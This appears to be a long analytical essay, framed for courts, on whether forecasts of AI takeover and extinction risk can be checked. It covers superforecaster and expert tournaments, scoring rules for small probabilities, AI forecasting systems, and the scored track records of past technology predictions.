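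Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. More generally, a good record can mislead, because a "no change" rule would give AI takeover a probability of zero and still keep its good record until a takeover happened.

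Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because people's errors partly cancel. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend. A court therefore has some reason to prefer a panel's median to one professor's number. But taking a median can't remove an error that most of the panel shares, as happened with AI progress, and it doesn't narrow the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

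The institute also tested whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions gave different estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill on short-term questions may be unrelated to judgment about 2100, or the test may have missed a real link, because 38 questions measure one person's skill only roughly and random measurement error pushes correlations toward zero. Either way, nobody can use this record to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

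More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, superforecasters will have given it only about 1.1 times the probability that the experts did.

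### The record since 2022

The superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, were part of a longer pattern. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast results on such tests between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. In the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still forecast too little progress. The most accurate forecasts came from Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus.

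Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar verdict on the 18 months to October 2026. Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, AI researchers had been less so, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

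Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three outcomes fell within the predicted range and two came much sooner. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, so two misses alone do not show bad calibration. The direction of the misses is more telling, because both forecasts were too slow, like nearly everyone else's.

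Todd made these forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 to question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but on one of them AI nearly reached the median forecasts before the survey closed. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

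The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In the same survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. A lawyer who used errors in the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts to challenge their present ones would be attacking views that many of them have since revised.

One group predicted recent progress well. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through a newsletter and social media posts by the AI Digest, forecast the year's results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were close on most of the other benchmarks, but too low on a cybersecurity test (they forecast 62%, and the result was 82%) and too high on a programming test (88%, against a result of 80.9%).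 Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

The survey can't show whether people who worry about AI forecast better than people who don't, because few people without that worry took part. Participants who expected AI to match humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

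The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a contrasting record. On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and has scored them every year since. Many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they "held up pretty well" and were overall a little too optimistic. Brooks predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

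Brooks gave dates without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. Most of the predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, which is wrong only if the event comes sooner. For example, Brooks predicted that a permanent colony on Mars would come no earlier than 2036. Brooks now calls the predictions about people on Mars wildly optimistic but still expects to mark them "not wrong". Brooks also judges the predictions, and marked seven of them before their dates had passed in a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Brooks relaxed the terms of the driverless taxi prediction to allow services in which remote staff can intervene, though this made the prediction easier to refute.

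Todd and Brooks can both be right, because Todd mostly scored predictions about AI's abilities and two companies' revenue, while Brooks mostly scored predictions about machines operating in streets, homes and space. Brooks argues that new ideas, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they move at the same speed. A forecast of AI takeover depends on both kinds of prediction, because the AI must become capable enough and also gain control of things in the world.

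### From months to decades

Except for Brooks's, these records cover a few years at most, while a forecast for 2100 covers some 75 years. Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they reach, but the decline is faster on some subjects than others. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts about world politics that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also declined faster on subjects where specialists had shown no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

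This is one of the few direct tests of whether short-run forecasting skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead, and it gives a modest reason to take that skill seriously when it is in the same subject. But the questions suited such a test, because borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, there are many countries to score, and governments had acquired nuclear weapons before. The experts could learn from those cases how a country behaves as it develops a bomb, whereas there has been no successful AI takeover to learn from.

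Forecasters can sometimes predict technology further ahead than politics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, notes that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. A forecaster can extend a regular trend for years, as long as the trend continues. This may help predict when AI will reach some level of ability, but it does little to predict what AI will then do, because there is no series of past takeover attempts to extrapolate from.

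### From capability to harm

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that does not show that their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk is too low. The estimate combines the chance that sufficiently powerful AI will exist by 2100 with the chance that such AI will cause extinction if it exists, and their errors on benchmarks bear mainly on the first.

If a superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.38% and gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, learning that powerful AI was certain to arrive would only double the risk estimate, to 0.76%. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For someone who started at 80%, learning this would raise the estimate to no more than 0.48%. To reach the experts' 3% this way, a superforecaster would have to have started with only a 13% chance of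 powerful AI this century.

Faster progress could also raise the risk by leaving less time to make AI safe or pass laws. That would increase the chance of extinction once powerful AI exists, but no benchmark measures by how much. A judge could fairly trust people less about a technology they have misjudged, but would still not know whether their estimate of the danger was too low or too high.

The mathematics question in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues shows that forecasters may treat a startling advance in AI as little evidence about risk. The solution OpenAI published in September 2026 points to a yes, which the skeptics had thought twice as likely as the concerned group did. But both groups had said in advance that a yes would barely change their estimates of catastrophe, and the concerned group's estimate would be slightly lower after a yes than after a no.

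It would be better to score forecasts of harm directly, but there are few of them. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. Their median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to establish much. The ratings also describe what a model could help someone do, so even these were forecasts of capability rather than of how many people would come to harm.

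Forecasts about AI's wider effects have erred in both directions. The same group expected the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total economic output, and so far it has not. So people who greatly underestimated what AI would be able to do were roughly right about some of its effects.

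### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for questions about extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups, asks the members of each to predict the other group's median forecast, and rewards those who come closest.

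The method gives forecasters a reason to think hard and report honestly, even though nobody will know the true answer for decades. If they believe that the people in the other group are skilled and trying to find the truth, their best guess at that group's median is the answer they would reach themselves by careful thought.

The reasoning fails for someone who thinks the others are wrong. If the professor puts the chance of AI takeover at 10% but expects the other group to say 1%, the winning answer is 1%. An organizer can ask for both numbers, as the 2022 tournament did, but then the reward depends only on the prediction about other people.

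In that tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' views tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger and colleagues found that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. The concerned participants might have had worse judgment, but people with low estimates also had an advantage whether or not they were right about AI. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, so they guess the median well if their own view is near it, and the median in this case was low.

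Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how closely they predict other forecasters' answers, so it cannot detect an error that everyone shares. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won it. A forecaster who had predicted the superforecasters' figure exactly would still have earned a perfect reciprocal score.

People can also mistake a prediction about opinions for a prediction about events. An early LEAP question described several paths that AI progress might take and asked what share of panelists would later say each one had occurred. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers were not probabilities of the paths, and the institute revised its wording. If every forecaster is sure that 20% of a panel will choose the fastest path and 80% a slower one, the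 average answer for the fastest path is 20%, though each forecaster may think that path has almost no chance of occurring.

### AI systems as forecasters

One problem with the professor's forecasts is that nobody can say exactly what method produced them. An AI forecasting system avoids this problem because its developers can keep one version of the software fixed and ask it thousands of questions, much as the researchers in *Smith* gave their examiners thousands of voice comparisons. This would produce a real error rate for a clearly defined method.

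The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about prices, conflicts, elections and other events. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

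Metaculus has run live contests between professional forecasters and AI systems since the third quarter of 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. These contests give AI forecasting a record of about two years, but no single system has a record that long because developers keep replacing the models. A judge would have to decide whether the errors of last year's version are evidence of this year's error rate.

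Easy questions are a problem here too. On half of ForecastBench's questions, the forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the scores they would have received by repeating that price. It found that 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. About half of these questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means bettors already considered the outcome nearly certain. Anyone could get an excellent Brier score on those questions by copying the price, without any forecasting skill.

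The institute values the market questions because they often call for judgment about "novel, one-off events". An election is one-off in that nobody can rerun it, but a forecaster can study hundreds of others and learn the result within months, neither of which is possible for AI takeover.

In principle, AI could speed up the testing of forecasts that span decades. A tester could give a system only what people knew in 1990, ask it about 2015, and score its answers the same day. But the models behind these systems have been trained on text written since 1990, and it is hard to be sure that the answers aren't in it. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests. It also notes that successful systems have avoided extreme probabilities by capping them. A system that never gives a probability below 1% can't distinguish the superforecasters'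 0.38% from a colleague's 0.1%, however long its record.

The reasoning behind an AI system's forecast may be more useful to a court than the probability itself. de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers can do little with a single probability. They also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. An AI system can search for base rates and analyze evidence for almost every part of a forecast, in half an hour rather than a week. A lawyer could then check those parts one by one, including any for which the system had found no past cases.

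## How many forecasts it takes to check a small probability

The colleague who puts the chance of AI takeover at 0.1% might defend the number by listing many events they called very unlikely, none of which happened. How much this proves depends on how long the list is. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 non-events are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

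Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for researchers reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that a trial in which no harm was seen does not show that the treatment is harmless. By this rule, the colleague would need about 3,000 forecasts of events that all did not happen to show that 0.1% is not too low. Showing the same for the superforecasters' 0.38% would take about 800. The tournament that produced that figure had answers to 38 questions by mid-2025. Even if all 38 had been about unlikely events that did not happen, the upper limit would be about 8%.

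### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that scores would almost never expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. Both forecasters know the true probabilities. F always reports them, and G does too, except that G never gives a number below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions each must answer before F, the better forecaster, has a 95% chance of getting the better score.

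Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that checking a small probability takes about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and about a hundred million with the log score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better.

The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one question in 100, and then only slightly. If e is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage over all questions is of the order of e² by the log score and e³ by the Brier score. Luck makes each score vary from question to question, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For the standard deviation to shrink to the size of F's advantage, N must be of the order of 1/e⁴ (a hundred million) for the log score or 1/e⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. With the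 constants included, the same assumptions give about two billion for the log score, so the estimate of a hundred million is too low.

Nearly all of that luck comes from giving F and G different questions, since one of them may get an easier set. If they answer the same questions, they score identically on every question whose true probability is above 1%, so the luck on those questions cancels out. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts of the same events and gives formulas for the mean and variance of the difference in scores. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out the same-question case, but the calculation takes only a few lines.

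Take a question whose true probability p is below e. By the Brier score, F's average advantage on it is (e − p)², and the variance of that advantage is 4(e − p)²p(1 − p). Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, the advantage is e³/3 and its variance is about e⁴/3. F has a 95% chance of leading when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives

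N = 1.645² × (e⁴/3) ÷ (e³/3)² ≈ 8/e².

By the log score, the average advantage and its variance are both about e²/4, and the same steps give N ≈ 11/e².

With a floor of 1%, that is about 81,000 questions by the Brier score and 108,000 by the log score. Only about 1,000 of them have true probabilities below 1%, and a tester who could pick those out could skip the rest. The calculation assumes that F's lead follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation because only four or five of those 1,000 events would happen. By a more careful count, F's chance of leading is roughly 93%.

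A gross exaggeration is easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe one forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. If the two gave those same probabilities for each of 300 independent events, and none happened, that result would be about 20 times as likely under the lower forecast. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the exaggeration of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". Their claim is more defensible for existing records, since few people have forecast 300 events of that kind, and fewer still have forecast the same 300 as a rival.

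Smaller disagreements take far more data. Serafini and colleagues consider two forecasts for 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. (The 0.1% is comparable to one estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, made in the days before one struck.) They prefer a forecast only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. This demanding test would identify the correct forecast only 15% to 30% of the time, would almost never favor the wrong one, and would otherwise be inconclusive. Serafini and colleagues recommend checking, before any results come in, how likely the data are to distinguish the forecasts. When an expert offers a track record, a court could similarly ask whether that record would have revealed the error if the expert's small probabilities had been three times too high.

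### Telling 3% from 0.38%

The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk from AI is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Suppose each group gave its same probability to every one of many independent events comparable to extinction from AI. Each event that happened would favor the experts' estimate by 7.9 to one (0.03 to 0.0038), and each that did not happen would favor the superforecasters' by 1.027 to one (0.9962 to 0.97).

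Because these ratios multiply from one event to the next, their logarithms add, which makes it easy to calculate the average gain. If 3% is right, each event adds on average

0.03 × ln 7.9 − 0.97 × ln 1.027 ≈ 0.036

to the logarithm of the odds in favor of 3%. Odds of 20 to one have a logarithm of about 3, so it would take about 80 events to reach them. If 0.38% is right, the average gain is about half as large, because non-events are weaker evidence, and it would take about 160.

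Those figures describe the average, and actual results would come in jumps. The table shows what 160 events could reveal.

| Events that happen, out of 160 | Odds from the record | Chance of this if 3% is right | Chance of this if 0.38% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 to 1 for 0.38% | 0.8% | 54% |
| One | 9 to 1 for 0.38% | 4% | 33% |
| Two | About even | 9% | 10% |
| Three | 7.5 to 1 for 3% | 15% | 2% |
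| Four or more | At least 61 to 1 for 3% | 71% | 0.3% |

The record would probably favor the right number, and would very seldom strongly favor the wrong one. But it would show only which of the two numbers fits better. If the true rate were 0.01%, the superforecasters' estimate would fit much better even though it was 38 times too high.

A sample of 160 is small by the standards of forecasting research, and platforms have settled many thousands of questions. But comparable events are scarce. A researcher could collect 160 elections that each had a candidate with almost no chance of winning, and find out who is better at telling a 3% chance from a 0.38% chance in elections. The results would be weak evidence about AI takeover, which has no agreed reference class.

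Questions closer to the subject tend to share causes, as the 2022 tournament's questions about AI benchmarks did. If 160 questions about accidents with AI systems fell into groups of ten, and either all or none of the events in each group happened, the questions would provide only as much evidence as 16 independent ones. Matching the evidence from 160 independent questions would take 1,600 questions grouped this way.

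### Whether scoring rewards high numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes forecasts of rare events upward. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance gets a log score of minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for that. But a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses very little. They conclude that it is rational for a forecaster who is unsure about a risk to report the higher end of the plausible range.

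They are right about forecasts of exactly zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to people who need to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it makes forecasters think hard before going so low. Above zero, whether the log score penalizes overestimates or underestimates more depends on how one measures the error. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%. Compared with forecasting 0.1%, a forecast of 1%, which is ten times too high, adds an average penalty of 0.0067 per question. That is nearly five times the 0.0014 added by a forecast of 0.01%, which is ten times too low. If one measures errors in percentage points instead, underestimates are penalized more. Forecasts of 0.19% and 0.01% both miss by 0.09 points, but the penalty for the low forecast is about five times as large.

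The two mistakes also show up at different times. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% loses a little every time nothing happens, while one who says 0.01% gains slightly each time nothing happens and loses heavily when an event occurs. There is a 90% chance that 100 questions will go by without an event, in which case the forecaster who said 0.01% will have a better score than someone who gave the true figure. Short records therefore make people who give very low numbers look more accurate than they are. This is a reason to be careful with the colleague's record of unlikely events that never happened, even though Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about exaggeration.

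The Brier score penalizes underestimates less severely than the log score does, because its penalty for a wrong forecast of zero is finite. Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than a forecast of 0.3%. They suggest that the log score may be the better choice for earthquake alarms, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. The same reasoning applies to comparing forecasters on rare disasters.

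None of this gives a forecaster a reason to exaggerate. The Brier and log scores are both proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes this property as a long-standing requirement for judging probability forecasts. Suppose the professor thinks the risk of takeover is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The best number to report is the average, 3.7%, and reporting 10% would worsen the expected score. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that these scores reward the mean, and add that many people would regard the median, here 1%, as the professor's true belief.

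The professor should be willing to bet at 3.7%, so the figure is not inflated. But a jury could easily take it as the professor's view of the most likely level of risk, when two of the three possibilities are much lower. Asking the professor for the range as well as the number would clear this up.

No forecaster will ever receive a penalty for underestimating the probability of human extinction, so the log score gives forecasters no direct reason to raise those estimates. People who have spent years answering scored questions might still avoid very low numbers out of habit, though that is a guess.

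### Asking for very small numbers

All these calculations assume that a forecaster who says 0.1% means 0.1%, but there is reason to doubt this. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) notes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. The institute wanted to find out whether skilled forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Some advocates of precaution argue that if they can't, society should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. One reader replied that people mostly overestimate, because they seldom think about anything rarer than 0.001% and so use that figure for much less likely events.

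An experiment on the public suggests how large the problem could be. The institute asked several hundred people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then gave the same people a list of known probabilities, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

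In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that when the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and picked the lowest number offered to express that. If so, neither 2% nor one in 30 million deserves much weight as an estimate.

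At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities and would probably change their answers less. But even a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would lower the experts' 3% to 0.005%, so the size of their shift would be worth knowing.

Researchers can test ways of asking for small probabilities by using rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then raised this to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger gave the answer as about one in 50,000. The comparison improved this estimate by raising it, whereas in the public survey a comparison had lowered the estimate. In a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, early results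 from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate small probabilities, but Karger did not yet know whether the results would hold up.

The institute also planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers set the true probabilities and can generate as many independent events as they like. This would provide a large enough sample, but it would leave open whether accuracy in simulated worlds carries over to the real one. To help bridge the two, Karger suggested working up through increasingly difficult questions, such as how likely lightning will be to kill a random person 50 years from now. Past deaths give a base rate, but technology may change that rate.

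## Using the accuracy of past technology predictions

Old predictions about technology are an obvious source for a court that wants an error rate for forecasts like the professor's, regardless of who makes them. People have published such predictions for well over a century, and many are now old enough to score. The share that came true ranges from 14% to 76% across the studies that have scored them, so a lawyer could find a figure to support or attack almost any forecast.

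### Two meanings of "base rate"

A lawyer who asks for the base rate might mean how often predictions of a certain kind came true, or how often events of a certain kind happened. Only the first resembles a method's error rate. In *Smith*, the first would be the share of the examiners' declared matches that were right, and the second would be the share of all the pairs that came from the same speaker.

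Even when the two figures are equal, one can be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose inventors have introduced 10,000 technologies since 1800, and none has taken control of humanity. Suppose also that people seriously predicted a takeover by five of them and were wrong each time. Both rates are zero, but five failures can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a success rate as high as 45% for such predictions. The zero in 10,000 looks much stronger, but it comes almost entirely from technologies, such as the zipper, that nobody would have expected to take control of anything.

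### What the main studies found

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped a little at most, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. People were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself.

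*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) puts the overall accuracy at about 45%. The judges gave high marks to satellite broadcasts received at home and the widespread use of computers in business, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

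About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright explains that computers and communications equipment were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more.

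Mullins, who worked on that study, then led another for Open Philanthropy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. Researchers could check 435 of them, and about 35% of those succeeded. This time, accuracy did not fall for longer-range forecasts: 34% succeeded at ten years and 36% beyond 20. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic forecasts only 18%.

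Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, while expert forecasts succeeded 16% of the time, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. The trend forecasts came from three documents with success rates ranging from 20% to 68%, so which document a forecast came from may matter as much as the method used to make it.

Mullins also concludes that every method beat a random guess, which goes beyond the evidence. The test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence that it was worse. With some outliers removed, experts scored 17%, while a guess would have scored 21%. The gap was too small to prove that the experts were worse than guessing, but this result does not show that they were better.

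The most favorable study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020, from sources that included a think-tank report and a novel. Ten Army scientists scored the forecasts, with partial credit for those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and other physical systems averaged 0.65.

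Much of the gap between 76% and 14% could come from the scoring rules. Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, allowed the predicted date to be off by 30% of the forecast's length. If a 1990 forecast said a device would appear in 2000, the device had to appear between 1997 and 2003, so the forecast counted as a failure if the device appeared in 1995. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. They also counted a technology if a working system had passed its tests in any country, even if no army used it.

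Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and removed the forecasters' caveats from the rest, so that "it is possible" became "will". Their list includes a forecast that combat aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. These forecasts contradict each other, and a collection that includes opposite forecasts has a good chance of getting at least one right.

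### Predictions about AI itself

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including the claims made for the first AI conference, at Dartmouth College. According to Armstrong's summary, experts were generally overconfident, and their judgment about when AI would arrive was unreliable. The cases illustrate how people go wrong, but they can't provide an error rate because there are only five and they were chosen for their fame.

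The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions to have an error rate, though estimates of it differ widely. Many of the predictions are about computers and their uses. An associate of Kurzweil's put his accuracy at 86%. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, scored the list of predictions that the associate had cited and found that 4 of 59, or 7%, had come true.

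Armstrong recruited volunteers to score the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that about as many of the 2009 predictions were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Armstrong considered this respectable because the predictions were too detailed for a guesser to get half of them right. The predictions for 2019 did much worse, with nearly three times as many false ratings as true ones.

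The volunteers disagreed about which of the 105 predictions for 2019 were true. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu's review, shows that the number of true predictions depends on how one combines their scores, which ran from 1 for true to 5 for false. Three predictions counted as true if the average had to be below 1.5, and eight if it had to be below 2. Six counted as true if the median had to be 1, and 14 if the most common score had to be 1. The hit rate therefore ranges from 3% to 13%.

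These predictions weaken the case for trusting forecasts about computing in general. Kahn and Wiener did well by expecting computers to keep improving. Kurzweil expected that too, but he also thought the improvement would accelerate and drive progress in medicine and many other fields. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

### The dispute over Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

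*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) is the most prominent defense of long-range prediction. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had thought about the future but were not famous for predicting it correctly. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned a consultancy, Arb Research, to score the predictions in their nonfiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, except for 69 that were ambiguous or near misses. The middle column is Karnofsky's totals minus his figures for technology.

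| Writer | Correct about technology alone | Correct about its economic or cultural effects | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. Asimov predicted in 1964 that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. The scorers also guessed how far each prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. Among the hardest predictions, Clarke got 14 of 24 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. But it is hard to judge in 2022 how surprising a prediction would have sounded in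 1964.

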